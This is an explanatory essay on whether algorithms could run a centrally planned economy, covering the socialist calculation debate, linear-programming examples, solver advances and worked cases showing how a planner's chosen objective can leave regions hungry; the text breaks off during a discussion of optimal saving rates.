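# Political risks and human costs of a highly efficient centrally planned economy run by algorithms

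## What is an economy planned by algorithms, and why do people fear it?

In a centrally planned economy, one authority decides which goods a country makes, which workers and materials go into them, and who receives them. The Soviet Union built such an economy in the late 1920s and early 1930s, and Central and Eastern Europe followed after the Second World War. An economy planned by algorithms would be the same arrangement, but software would do most of the work that ministries once did on paper, using data about factories, stocks and people's needs to produce a plan. The planner, meaning whoever or whatever sets the plan, could be a ministry, a program, or a program with people who control it.

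The usual objection to central planning is that it can't work, and critics point to the shortages and idle factories of the Soviet period. Another objection applies even if it does work. If the software is good, the factories run and the shops are full, somebody still chose the software's goals, somebody can still change them, and everyone else depends on the result for their job, food and housing. Better computers don't remove that worry, and they may make it more pressing.

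### Prices and orders

All economic activity involves some planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek (1945) pointed out that the real dispute is over whether one authority plans for the whole system or many separate people each plan their own part. He used tin to illustrate the second arrangement. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and a can manufacturer who has never heard of the mine responds to the higher price by using less tin or switching to another material. Demand for that other material then rises, so its producers expand. Nobody orders these changes, and most of the people who make them never learn what caused them.

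In a planned economy the planner has to do all this deliberately. When someone reports that the mine has closed, the planner works out who uses tin, which uses matter least, what each factory could use instead and how much more of the substitute other factories must make, and then sends out new orders. This is slow and easy to get wrong. But defenders of planning have long stressed that a planner can decide that hospitals get their tin first, whereas a higher price takes tin away from whoever can't afford it, even if they were making something vital.

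### What the program computes

A small example shows what planning software does. A village kitchen that bakes for its neighbours has 14 kilograms of flour and 10 hours of oven time. A batch of bread takes 2 kilograms of flour, a batch of cakes takes 1 kilogram, and each batch takes one hour in the oven. The committee that runs the kitchen values a batch of bread at 5 points and a batch of cakes at 3.

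That scoring rule is called the objective function, and the algorithm searches for the plan with the highest score. The limits on flour and oven hours are called constraints. The optimal plan within those limits is four batches of bread and six of cakes, which scores 38 points. Baking only bread would use up the flour after seven batches and score 35.

The algorithm also gives a shadow price for each constraint, which is how much the objective would rise if that constraint were one unit looser. With one more kilogram of flour, the kitchen could replace a batch of cakes with a batch of bread and reach 40 points, so the shadow price of flour is 2. One more hour of oven time would allow three batches of bread and eight of cakes, for 39 points, so the shadow price of an oven hour is 1. The committee now knows, without anyone having bought or sold anything, that it should look for more flour before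 a second oven.

These results depend on the committee's scores of 5 and 3. If it had scored bread and cakes equally, only the oven would have limited the total, and an extra kilogram of flour would have added nothing. Economists call the values that someone builds into an objective function planners' preferences. Constraints can reflect values too. If the committee promises the village at least five batches of bread, it gives up one point by its own scoring, because the best possible score drops to 37.

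"Optimal", then, means only that a plan has the highest score under a given objective and constraints. "Efficient" is just as easy to misread. An outcome is efficient when nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, so it can be efficient for one family to eat all the bread if they would mind giving up a slice.

### The calculation debate

The argument over whether a planner could do this for a whole country is about a century old. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), Ludwig von Mises accepted that a socialist state could distribute consumer goods sensibly. People would get coupons and trade what they didn't want, as a teetotaller would with his beer, and rates of exchange would emerge. But the state would own all the machines, land and raw materials, so these would never be traded and would have no prices. Mises asked how the state would then choose between damming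 a river for electricity and extending a coal mine. Each option uses hundreds of different things at many stages, and without prices the state has no common unit for adding them up.

The kitchen example shows a weakness in this argument, because nobody traded the flour either and it still ended up with a price of sorts. Oskar Lange, a Polish economist and socialist, made a related argument in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936). In his scheme, a central planning board sets the prices of machines and materials. Managers of state factories treat those prices as given, produce as cheaply as they can, and expand until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for. The board raises a price when demand exceeds supply and lowers it when goods pile up. Robert Heilbroner, an American economist who was a student at the time, later recalled the board's task as little more than watching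 the inventories in its warehouses, and said the economists of the day thought Lange had won (quoted in Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024, *The Socialist Calculation Debate*).

Hayek's reply focused on information rather than arithmetic. He agreed that a single mind that knew all the facts would need something like shadow prices, "attaching to each kind of scarce resource a numerical index", and could conceivably reach the same answer as the market. But he objected that no such mind exists, because the facts are scattered among people who each know a few of them. For example, one person knows that a machine in a workshop stands idle on Thursdays, and another knows that a cargo ship is leaving port half empty. Much of this changes daily, and some of it nobody can write down. Statistics make matters worse, because to produce them an office has to lump together things that differ in place and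 quality, and those differences may be what matters for the decision. This is the knowledge problem, which the kitchen committee did not face because it could see its own flour.

Lange returned to the question in the 1960s in an essay called *The Computer and the Market*. His answer to Hayek was now "so what's the trouble?", because, he wrote, an electronic computer could solve the equations in less than a second. Whether a computer could do this for a whole country is a technical question, but even if it could, that would not answer Hayek's objection, which was about where the numbers in the equations come from. By 1990 the Soviet bloc was collapsing, and Heilbroner announced in *The New Yorker* that Mises had been right after all.

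### What the planners really did

Soviet planning looked little like the theory. In *Optimizing things in the USSR*, the data scientist Chris Said (2016) describes a system that ran on balance sheets and hand calculation through the 1960s. Each year administrators set output targets, estimated the available inputs, and told every factory what it would receive and what it had to produce. They took shortcuts because there were hundreds of thousands of commodities, far too many to balance by hand.

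Planners tracked only the 10,000 or so most important goods, and factories sat idle for months for lack of some minor part that no one had planned. Planners also corrected targets only one step back. If they raised the target for one product, they raised the targets of its suppliers but often not those of the suppliers' suppliers, which caused the next shortage. They counted steel tubes by weight in a few broad classes, although tubes came in thousands of types. Factories could meet their targets most easily by making thick tubes, so thin ones were always scarce. Tonnage was a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people really want.

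Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet mathematician who later won a Nobel prize in economics, had invented a better method called linear programming. This technique, which is behind the kitchen example, finds the highest-scoring plan when the objective and the constraints are simple sums. In the late 1960s a group known as the optimal planners applied it to the steel industry, where some 60,000 customers wanted 10,000 kinds of product from 500 producers. They had modest success, but politicians kept inefficient cement works open that should have closed according to the calculations. Administrators also went on setting the values of goods in an unprincipled way, so even a correct calculation often maximised something senseless.

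The optimal planners wanted to do the same for the whole economy, and later advocates still rely on their arguments. They argued that market prices come from traders' guesses and that a computer could find the right prices more exactly. More importantly, they argued, markets give the most to whoever has the most money, whereas a planner could choose an objective that spreads goods more equally, favours books over alcohol, and treats full employment as a constraint. The leadership never adopted their proposal.

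Attempts to plan economies through computer networks also failed. In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide cybernetic network to the Soviet authorities, which alarmed the CIA enough that it set up a special task force, according to Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*. Chile came closer to building one in the early 1970s, when its socialist government invited the British cybernetician Stafford Beer to design Cybersyn, a system in which factories across the country would send production data to a central network. According to QOSHE's *Could Artificial Intelligence Finally Make Central Planning Work?* (2026), officials were to follow the economy on screens in an operations room. Pinochet's coup ended the project. History therefore offers many examples of central planning and some of local optimisation, but none of an optimal plan for an entire economy, so any prediction of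 how such a plan would treat people, hopeful or not, is based on partial cases.

### Why the idea is back

Faith in planning had already begun to recover before the recent advances in AI. Boettke and colleagues, who side with Mises, attribute this to the 2008 financial crisis, climate change, inequality and growing computing power. In August 2026 Martin Sandbu, the European economics commentator of the *Financial Times*, put the case for planning to a wide readership in a column. An extract appears in *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026), published by INDEP, a network of people who favour democratic economic planning. In it, Sandbu suggests that AI, which most people assume will intensify capitalism, "could serve as the handmaid of the socialist planned economy". In his account, an AI might use predictions from the data that people's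 devices already record to work out who wants what, and who can make it at what cost, better than prices could.

The replies were quick and mostly hostile. Streetwise Professor's blog post *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem* makes the sharpest point, arguing that an AI that learns what people want from market transactions would lose its data once it replaced the market. That seems right for machines and materials, which is where Mises saw the problem. It is less convincing for consumer goods, because a planner could leave the shops open and track what sells, as Lange's board would have done.

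The Dutch pension investor APG makes a different argument in *AI and the upside-down world* (2026). APG grants that an AI might work out how many trousers and shoes to make today, but argues that much of the relevant information does not exist until somebody tries something. Few consumers were asking for an iPhone in 2006. APG admits that an AI could run experiments too, but someone would have to decide which experiments get resources and when to give up on them. In a market, millions of people make those decisions independently.

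Followers of Mises think this whole discussion of knowledge is a distraction. In the Property and Freedom Society's *Ammous debunking the AI can solve the socialist calculation problem nonsense* (2026), the economist Saifedean Ammous replies that the problem is a lack of ownership, because no computer can calculate properly with capital that nobody stands to lose. On this view, Amazon can plan for hundreds of millions of people, while a minister in socialist Estonia could not plan even for that tiny country. The contrast is a good one, but most of the people who do Amazon's planning don't own Amazon, so the argument has to depend on the company's shareholders and on market prices.

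Even some AI companies are sceptical. In July, the AI firm Thinking Machines cited Hayek to argue against pooling knowledge "for the use of a centralized intelligence", as quoted by the economics blogger DBx (2026).

### Suppose it works

Nearly all of these replies argue that Sandbu's planned economy would perform badly. The economist Daron Acemoglu had made a different kind of argument in a 2023 column for Project Syndicate. He called it "a very big if" whether an AI could do all the data collection and computation that markets do, but said that even if it could, "the concentration of power in the hands of a central authority" would still be a major cause for concern.

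Acemoglu's evidence was the famine that killed, by his figure, five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. In his account, Stalin had enough information to compute the right allocation but used it to take as much grain as possible through procurement, the compulsory delivery of grain to the state in quantities the state sets. Historians still argue over the causes of the famine, but if Acemoglu is right, it shows that giving a planner good information does not protect the people who depend on the planner. It does not show that every planner would behave like Stalin, and a defender of planning can fairly answer that Stalin faced no elections, courts or free press. Acemoglu's worry extends beyond socialism, since he thinks Google and Microsoft are also centralising information, and his remedy is regulation. Hot Air's *Could AI Undermine Hayek's Point About the Limits of Central Planning* (2026)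 quotes the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson voicing a similar fear of "extreme concentration — both economic and political".

Acemoglu's point is easier to assess once the different ways in which a plan can hurt people are apart. There are four of them.

The planner can miscalculate. Soviet administrators who corrected plans only one step up the supply chain left factories without parts, and people went without goods that nobody had meant to deny them. Faster computers and better algorithms directly help prevent such errors.

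The data given to a planning algorithm can be false. Soviet managers routinely lied about what their factories could produce in order to get more resources, and Said reports that central planners came to prefer the CIA's estimates for some commodities to those of their own local party bosses. FEE, a free-market publisher, describes planned economies in which managers hoard inputs and game their targets. Sensors and automatic records would help, but they are not a sure fix, because managers who would lose out from accurate data have every reason to tamper with the sensors.

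If the objective is bad, the program finds the best plan for the wrong goal, even with correct arithmetic and accurate data. If the formula rewards output and gives no weight to sleep, safety or people too ill to work, the optimal plan provides for them only as far as the constraints require. This can happen without ill will, just as the kitchen committee might forget the neighbour who can't eat wheat.

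The people in control can also abuse the plan. They can cut the rations of a region that resists them, or keep the good flats for their supporters. A person who goes hungry may not be able to tell abuse from a bad objective. But honest planners would want to correct a bad objective once they found out who was suffering, while abusers would not want to change the plan, since the suffering serves their purpose or does them no harm.

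Both matter more under a central plan. Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher, used the word "entitlement" for the food and goods a person can lawfully obtain through work, trade, ownership or public support. In a market economy, these come from many sources. Under a full central plan, the planner sets wages, rations and prices, and people may have little left to own or trade, so one decision can remove all their entitlements at once.

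A "highly efficient" planned economy has overcome wrong calculation and false data, but it can still have a bad objective or be abused. Said reached a similar conclusion in 2016. He thought computers and tracking devices might one day overcome the technical obstacles to a planned economy, but he could not see how anyone would choose an objective function that satisfied people democratically, or how political freedom would survive.

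## Could algorithms make central planning efficient?

Wrong calculations and false data are two of the ways a plan can hurt people, and good software is supposed to fix both. Its ability to fix the calculations is easier to check, because mathematicians can estimate how much computation a plan takes, and researchers have recently solved very large problems of the same mathematical type. It is harder to tell whether software can fix the data, because that depends on what people know, what they are willing to report, and whether anyone would have that knowledge without markets.

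### A thousand years of arithmetic

Shalizi (2012), a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known argument that planning an economy takes too much computation. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* examines how long a computer would need to draw up the kind of plan that Kantorovich wanted for the whole Soviet economy.

He started from the fastest methods of the time, called interior-point methods. Suppose a plan has n variables, meaning quantities to decide, and m constraints. The number of arithmetic steps these methods need is at most proportional to

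(m + n)^1.5 × n^2 × log(1/ε)

where ε is the error the planner will put up with. If constraints multiply in step with variables, the time grows as n to the power 3.5. Doubling the size of the plan makes the calculation about 11 times longer, and a plan a thousand times bigger takes about 30 billion times as long.

Shalizi then put in real numbers. The economist Alec Nove had counted about 12 million different products in the USSR of 1983, down to types of ball bearing and sizes of brown shoe. In 2012 a good commercial program could handle 12 million variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. But the plan has to treat a winter coat in Smolensk and the same coat in Moscow as different goods, or it will ignore transport. With a thousand places, which he thought very conservative, 12 million variables become 12 billion, and the time to compute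 a single plan rises from one second to 30 billion seconds, or roughly a thousand years.

Shalizi also explained why the obvious shortcuts fail. Accepting a rougher answer saves little time, because computing time depends only logarithmically on the allowed error, ε. As far as anyone knew, calculating only the prices and letting people trade at them took as much work as calculating the plan. Splitting the economy into independent pieces would save a great deal of time, but the pieces all need labour, so they aren't independent. A planner could ignore these links and solve each piece separately, but Shalizi pointed out that each computer would then be very like a firm, and the mismatches between their plans would look much like the disorder of a market.

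### Thirteen billion variables in half an hour

Fourteen years later, Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026), in *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, reported solving a linear program with 13.6 billion variables, slightly more than in Shalizi's thousand-year plan, in about 32 minutes. They used 76 graphics processors (GPUs), many of them several years old, on a university cluster.

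Faster hardware explains only part of this, because the method is also different. At every step, an interior-point method must factorise a huge matrix, which amounts to solving a large set of simultaneous equations. *D-PDLP* (2026) explains that this work is largely sequential, so it is hard to share among many processors. The newer solvers avoid factorisation by guessing a plan and a set of shadow prices, then repeatedly using each to correct the other.

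In the village kitchen, suppose the solver currently prices a kilogram of flour at 1 point and an hour of oven time at 1 point. A batch of bread then uses 3 points' worth of resources and earns 5, and a batch of cakes uses 2 and earns 3, so the solver plans more of both. When the plan needs more than the 14 kilograms of flour and 10 oven hours available, the solver raises both prices. It keeps correcting them until flour is worth 2 and oven time 1, because each batch then uses resources worth exactly what it earns, 5 points for bread and 3 for cakes. Lange wanted his planning board to do almost the same thing with its warehouses, but the solver can settle the prices without letting real bread go stale.

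Each round of corrections needs only simple multiplications that thousands of processors can share, but nobody knows in advance how many rounds a problem will take. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) notes that specialists long doubted such methods could give accurate answers. *PDLP* (2025) describes Google's solver, which partly got around this with a final stage that looks for a plan that is only roughly optimal but almost exactly respects the constraints. This suits an economic planner, because falling one per cent short of the best possible plan does little harm, while a plan that uses steel the country doesn't have will leave a factory idle.

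Solving the 13.6-billion-variable problem is consistent with Shalizi's argument, because his formula is an upper limit for one family of methods and he said that special structure in a problem might allow a shortcut. This problem has a lot of special structure. It is an artificial shipping problem with just 34 goods, and nearly all of its variables are possible routes between 20,000 factories and 20,000 warehouses. It has only about 2 million constraints. Shalizi's full Soviet plan would need 12 billion, one for each good in each place, to check that supply covers use. That is about 70 times the most that Deza and colleagues handled in any solved problem, which was 163 million, in a calculation about the shortest tour of 100 million stars.

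A problem's difficulty also depends on more than its size. Two of their test problems, both about locating hidden sources of heat, have 32 million variables each and the same number of constraints, but one took eight hours on eight GPUs and the other remains unsolved.

Shalizi's other mathematical objection has held up better. Linear programming assumes that the ten-thousandth towel costs as much to make as the first. But a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly the same whether the plane is full or empty, and planners can't schedule half a flight. Fixed costs like these require yes-or-no decisions, and no general method solves such problems quickly at large scale, so planners would have to settle for decent solutions that may not be optimal.

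Even so, the thousand-year figure no longer works as an argument against planning. A planner who grouped similar goods together could probably calculate a good plan for a large country's main products within hours and recalculate it when something went wrong. Companies already do this on a smaller scale. *Large-Scale Regularized Matching on GPU Clusters* (2026), by researchers at LinkedIn, Nubank and OpenAI, reports that firms matching millions of users to advertisements and content regularly re-solve very large linear programs as the inputs slowly change.

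### Knowledge that can travel

Even a fast solver needs numbers, and Hayek's objection concerns how a planner would get them. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) makes the most careful case that AI weakens this objection, using a model of how AI changes who should control what.

Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, for example a café chain and the people who run two of its cafés. Everyone puts in effort that no contract can spell out, such as learning a neighbourhood's tastes. Afterwards they divide the proceeds, and each person's share depends partly on what they could earn if negotiations broke down. A manager who owns her café could still run it alone, which gives her a reason to learn what the neighbours like. If headquarters owns it, she has nothing to fall back on and will try less hard. But a headquarters that owns both cafés can coordinate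 them.

Two numbers describe this trade-off. λ (lambda) is the coordination gain: how many times more a manager's extra effort produces when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one. α (alpha) is local autonomy, the share of that effort's value that the manager could get without headquarters, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. In the equation for a manager's incentives, central ownership contributes λ/6 where local ownership contributes 1/6 + α/2. Multiplying through by six gives their condition. Central ownership produces more in total whenever

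λ > 1 + 3α

If managers can do nothing alone (α = 0), any gain from coordination is enough for centralisation to win. If they could get a fifth of the value alone, coordination has to make their effort more than 1.6 times as productive. The threshold rises to 2.5 times if they could get half the value alone, and to 4 times if they could get all of it. Centralisation can still win when λ is below these thresholds, because headquarters always works harder when it owns everything.

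Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's idea of local knowledge. Suppose a café is worth nothing without knowledge of its neighbourhood, and only its manager can have that knowledge. Headquarters can own the second café's ovens, but they add nothing without the second manager, so the coordination gain disappears and local ownership is always better. If AI can extract the knowledge from sales records, sensors and transcripts, headquarters can own it along with the ovens, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. Their example is a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream, the kind of local fact Hayek described. A shopkeeper once knew this best, but Walmart's analysts can now find it in till data.

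They also consider a headquarters that can handle only K of its N managers. The condition then becomes λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). For a chain of 100 cafés with α at one fifth, a headquarters that can keep track of ten needs a coordination gain of about 12, while one that can keep track of all 100 needs only about 1.2. More processing power therefore favours centralisation even if nobody's knowledge changes.

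From this they predict bigger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they find early signs of all three. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a program to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," its co-founder Debbi Fields said. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. These trends fit the model, but nearly all began long before modern AI, and cheap transport or lax competition law could produce the same pattern.

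The bigger limitation is that the model assumes an answer to Hayek's question. It works out what follows if local knowledge becomes transferable, but can't show how much of it will. It also models firms, which can look up the market prices of flour and ovens, while a planner who has absorbed every firm in the country can't. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list some other obstacles, including rare cases on which machines have little data, delays in communication, and laws or customs that keep people in charge. They expect such cases to cover a shrinking share of the economy.

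### What people don't or won't report

Craig Pirrong, the economist who writes as Streetwise Professor, thinks only a small share of economic knowledge can be transferred to a planner. An AI might guess which car he would buy, but he doubts it could know how he weighs free time against more income, which is private and may change from day to day. In production, machines break and workers find better ways of using them that they often can't explain. His best argument is that firms spend heavily on accounting systems and bonus schemes because employees know things their employers don't. If a company can't get this information from its own staff, a planner is unlikely to get it easily from everyone.

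However, large firms run on plans without ever solving the problem of extracting information, so a planner that did no better might still keep people fed and housed. But unlike firms, a planner would have no rivals to take its customers when it got things wrong.

Some of the information might also not exist under central planning. Boettke and Candela revisited Mises's argument about ownership and prices in a 2023 article about "technosocialism". The economist Lynne Kiesling, who quotes them in Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, distinguishes computation, which is processing data, from economic calculation, which is people judging what they would give up. She argues that data are only a trace of these judgements, so a computer can't replace the people who make them.

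Modern solvers weaken half of this objection, because they can price steel or cotton just as the kitchen's algorithm priced flour. But somebody still has to supply the values of the final goods and the recipes for making them. Open shops would reveal the values. The recipes are more of a problem, because firms discover many of them only when competition forces them to look. With shadow prices, a planner can work out how best to use the known ways of making shoes, but not whether a better way exists.

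Planning therefore looks weakest at innovation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, Gmeiner and Harper admit that markets waste a lot. About 40 per cent of new consumer products fail, and only half of the American businesses founded in 2012 survived five years. But they think markets do better than planners because a business that loses money soon has to close, which ends its mistakes. A planning system would need its own way of detecting failures and shutting them down. Soviet politicians kept cement works open against the calculations, which suggests how hard this would be. Gmeiner and Harper also worry that if the system misjudges what a factory makes, its next plan will create more wrong data, which later plans will use, spreading the mistake through long supply chains.

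Lying is a harder problem for planners than honest error. Shalizi, who was willing to assume away most practical difficulties, wrote that there is no good mathematical way to deal with people who lie to the planners about what they have and what they can do. Statistical methods can average out random mistakes, but if a hundred managers all understate their capacity, the average will be too low.

### A simulated contest

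Planning clearly outperformed markets in a June 2026 computer simulation. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) generated artificial economies with 150 industries, ten regions and seven groups of people with different needs. A planner observed demand with some error, calculated how much every industry had to produce, and put essential goods first. In the market version, 140 firms adjusted their output and prices over ten rounds. Another market version had more hedging, meaning a cushion of extra supply, and smoother prices.

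A separate program scored the results on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet needs, inequality, corruption, rights violations and pollution. Lower scores are better. The "holdout" worlds are those Fernández Salguero kept out of the main set.

| Average loss | Planner | Market | Market with more hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten training worlds | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Five holdout worlds | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
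| 100 additional worlds | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.287 |

The planner performed best in every simulated world, even when the program searched for attacks, such as cyber disruption or corruption, that might change that result. In a simulated fuel shortage, about 8 per cent of essential demand went unmet under the planner, compared with 78 per cent under the ordinary market.

Fernández Salguero doesn't believe that this shows planning to be better, and much of the paper explains why. The 140 firms were scattered at random over 150 industries, so a typical world had 61 industries with no firm, and no firm could move into them. The planner knew which industries supply which others, but the firms didn't use that information. The planner also received a noisy version of the "hidden" local knowledge that Hayek said a planner can't have. The scoring program counted all of the planner's output as available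 to consumers, including the materials that industries use up in supplying each other. The planner had a rule for protecting essential goods, but the simulated market lacked the rationing and emergency purchasing that real market economies use. Four of the five holdout worlds were of the same types as the training worlds, so they tested little that was new.

The code sets the planner's rights violations to zero in advance, so a planner that confiscated homes or forced people to work would score the same as one that did neither. Fernández Salguero calls the resulting safety test tautological.

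The simulation also included participants who exaggerated their needs by 15 to 140 per cent. They ended up worse off than if they had told the truth, and the audit caught 91 per cent of them. But the auditor in the model had an independent and fairly accurate signal of what everybody really needed, and a planner with such a signal would hardly need to ask people. The experiment therefore shows that heavy penalties deter lies when the truth is easy to check. It is weak evidence about a factory manager whose spare capacity nobody else can see.

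### Electricity, the working example

Central optimisation does run one important industry, electricity. Over the past three decades or so, many electricity systems have adopted a method that Streetwise Professor compares to Lange's market socialism. In much of the United States, a regional operator collects offers from power producers and bids from buyers for each location and each hour, sometimes for intervals as short as five minutes. It feeds these into an optimisation program that can handle yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to start a power station. The program decides which stations run and how much they generate, and the operator updates these instructions as conditions change. The price at each place on the grid is essentially a shadow price, the cost of supplying one more unit there.

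This is better evidence for planning than any simulation, because the operator solves a hard problem with fixed costs, under time pressure, for something people can't live without. But electricity is about the easiest case. A kilowatt-hour is the same whoever makes it, and meters record nearly all of it. The producers are also separate businesses with a financial reason to report their costs fairly honestly, since an owner who asks too much may see the station stand idle and one who asks too little may run it at a loss. They work out those costs from the market prices of gas, coal and labour. If the state owned every power station and mine, the program could still run, but the operator would need some other reason to trust the reported costs.

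### How far governments have gone

Governments are interested in AI for economic management, but they mostly use it for smaller jobs. Russia's finance ministry plans to have AI models help forecast federal budget revenue, according to *Минфин планирует использовать ИИ для прогноза доходов госбюджета* (Ведомости, 2026), but people still decide how to spend the money. In November the Russian government also finished a draft national plan for AI, which Мамров (2026), in *В России подготовили национальный план по внедрению искусственного интеллекта*, describes as a tool for making domestic industries more competitive. The government writes this plan itself, and its purpose is to spread AI through the economy.

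China is the more interesting case because it has both a planning tradition and a strong AI industry. In August, *ИИ-коммунизм*, on the Russian state broadcaster's site Вести.ru, relayed a report from The Economist that Chinese economists seriously regard AI as a cure for the shortages of Soviet-style planning. Official policy is more cautious. The Lowy Institute's *Chinese ambassador’s rosy pitch masks Xi’s top-down power play* calls Beijing's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 above all a statement of political intent that owes little to nostalgia for Mao's economy. Gmeiner and Harper describe how China's earlier reforms let firms sell on the open market once they had met their state targets, which preserved prices and incentives alongside the plan.

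Before the new plan, local officials had raced to build data centres to hit national targets, often with little regard for electricity supply or demand, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. The plan now gives the central government more say over where computing capacity goes. Like the Soviet steel tubes, the data centres were a proxy, and officials overbuilt the hardware that better planning would run on.

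None of these governments lets an algorithm decide what the country produces and who gets it. Ministries may use optimisation more than they disclose, but planning a whole economy by computer remains a debated proposal.

### A fair assumption

The evidence supports a limited version of the premise. A planner with modern solvers could probably calculate good plans for standard, easily measured goods, such as grain, cement, electricity, medicines and basic housing, and revise them quickly. It would probably do worse with fashion, specialised machinery and products not yet invented. Whether people would report data honestly depends more on the consequences they face than on the software. Gmeiner and Harper think an AI-planned economy would eventually fail, but they still conclude that AI makes socialism "more of a public choice issue than an economic calculation issue", meaning that the main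 trouble would come from the interests of the people in charge.

It therefore seems fair to assume that the planner is competent, with correct sums, mostly accurate data and no chronic shortages of ordinary goods. This is generous and may never be true of an entire economy. But it is the right assumption for testing the political objection, because any danger that remains under a competent planner can't be blamed on bad arithmetic. It also covers nearly everything that matters for survival, since a planner would be best at handling essential goods, and people can live without the newest phone.

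## Why would an optimal plan still make people suffer?

Even if every factory reported truthfully, the planner knew what each household needed, and the solver found the exact optimum in seconds, people could still go hungry, work to exhaustion, or give up most of what they produce. This is because someone has to choose the objective function, which defines what counts as optimal.

### Choosing the score

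An algorithm can rank plans only after someone has told it what makes one plan better than another. "Make as much as possible" isn't enough, because past some point making more towels means making fewer nappies, and someone has to decide how many nappies a towel is worth. A firm can settle this by looking at its profit. Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* explains why a planner can't. The planner sets the prices, so the economy's total profit would depend on numbers the planner had made up. Money is also a claim on things that other people make, so it makes little sense for a whole economy to maximise its claims on itself.

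Kantorovich avoided this by letting planners fix a "given assortment", meaning a set ratio between goods. The algorithm then only had to make as many complete sets as the inputs allowed. In the village kitchen, the committee could drop its scores of 5 for bread and 3 for cakes and ask for two batches of bread to every three of cakes. One such set takes 7 kilograms of flour and 5 hours of oven time, so the kitchen can make two sets, or four batches of bread and six of cakes, which is the same plan as before. Choosing the ratio expresses the planners' preferences just as choosing the scores did, even if the committee never writes down a price.

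At the scale of a country, nobody has real opinions about most of these trade-offs. Shalizi points out that a single planner, even a dictator, would have to invent nearly all the weights for millions of goods or generate them by some arbitrary rule. A parliament could vote on broad totals, but officials or a program would then fill in the details, and each detail puts some people's needs ahead of others'. Modern software could guess the weights from what people buy, but that depends on their incomes, which the planner also sets under a full central plan.

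So every plan reflects someone's values, and the people who live under it may not share them. The harm this can cause is easiest to see in examples small enough to check by hand.

### Grain for two regions

A planner has 100 tonnes of grain to divide between two regions, A and B. The grain feeds workers and animals, who then produce goods. Each tonne sent to A leads to 3 units of output and each tonne sent to B leads to 2, but A can't use more than 80 tonnes. Each region needs 40 tonnes to avoid hunger. The planner wants as much output as possible, so the objective function is

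3a + 2b

where a and b are the tonnes that go to each region. The optimal plan sends 80 tonnes to A and 20 to B, for 280 units of output. Region B gets half of what it needs. The plan is efficient, since B can eat more only if A gets less, and the arithmetic is perfect. Hunger just doesn't appear in the formula.

The plan would be the same if a tonne in A produced only 2.01 units instead of 3. When the objective is a simple sum, even the slightest advantage sends A all the grain it can use. An official with only rough figures and some doubts might have split the grain more evenly, which would have left B better off.

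The shadow prices are also misleading, because they make grain look less scarce when people are hungry. Under this plan, an extra tonne of grain would go to B and add 2 units of output, so the shadow price of grain is 2. If the planner had already guaranteed B its 40 tonnes, an extra tonne would go to A and the shadow price would be 3.

A planner who cares about output has some reason to feed people, because hungry people work badly, and the figure of 2 units per tonne could already allow for this. But that reason protects people only as long as their work is worth at least as much as their food, so it doesn't protect someone too old or too ill to work. The extra output from A might buy grain abroad, but the plan will include that purchase only if somebody has put B's hunger into the objective or the constraints.

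The better reply is to guarantee B its 40 tonnes. The optimal plan then gives A 60 tonnes and B 40, and output is 260 units. Giving B the 20 extra tonnes reduces output by 20 units, or about 7 per cent, which most people would think a small loss to keep a region from hunger. The program reports the output lost per guaranteed tonne, here one unit, so the planner can't claim to be unaware of the trade-off.

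The guarantee fails in a bad year. If the harvest is 70 tonnes and the two regions need 80 in total, the solver will find no plan that satisfies the constraints, and someone will have to choose a rule for dividing the harvest.

| Rule | A gets | B gets | Output | Who goes short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest output, no guarantees | 70 | 0 | 210 | B gets nothing |
| Feed A first | 40 | 30 | 180 | B, by 10 tonnes |
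| Feed B first | 30 | 40 | 170 | A, by 10 tonnes |
| Share equally | 35 | 35 | 175 | Both, by 5 tonnes |

When constraints can't all be met, engineers often let the program break them and subtract penalty points when it does. Suppose the planner subtracts the same number of points for each missing tonne in either region. Any penalty above 1 point per tonne protects both regions in a normal year. In the bad year, however large the penalty, A gets 40 tonnes and B, the less productive region, gets 30 and takes the whole shortage. This happens because a missing tonne carries the same penalty in both regions and A's extra output breaks the tie. If the penalty instead rose steeply with the size of each region's shortfall, the plan would give each region close to 35 tonnes. The technical choice of how to calculate the penalty therefore decides which people go hungry, but people in B would see only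 a smaller ration.

### Sacrifice for the future

A planner also has to divide output between people alive now and people who will live later. Whatever the country puts into new machines, roads and schools, it can't eat. Econ-ARK's *Gross Saving and Growth in the RCK Model*, a teaching note from Johns Hopkins University, derives the best share to save in a standard model of economic growth. When the value of consumption follows a logarithm, so that a person who already has twice as much gets half as much from one more unit, the long-run share is

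s = α(g + δ) / (ρ + g + δ)

Here g is the yearly growth that comes from better technology, δ is the share of machines and buildings that wears out each year, and α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 per cent. The planners can measure all three. The discount rate, ρ, is how much less a person's well-being counts for each year that it lies in the future. The planners choose it according to their own preferences, because it cannot be measured.

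If growth is 2 per cent, capital wears out at 5 per cent a year and α is 0.6, the country should save 42 per cent of its output with a discount rate of 3 per cent, and 60 per cent with a discount rate of zero. An α of 0.6 is high but reasonable if capital includes education and knowledge. With an α of one third, which is more usual when capital means only machines and buildings, the shares are 23 and 33 per cent.

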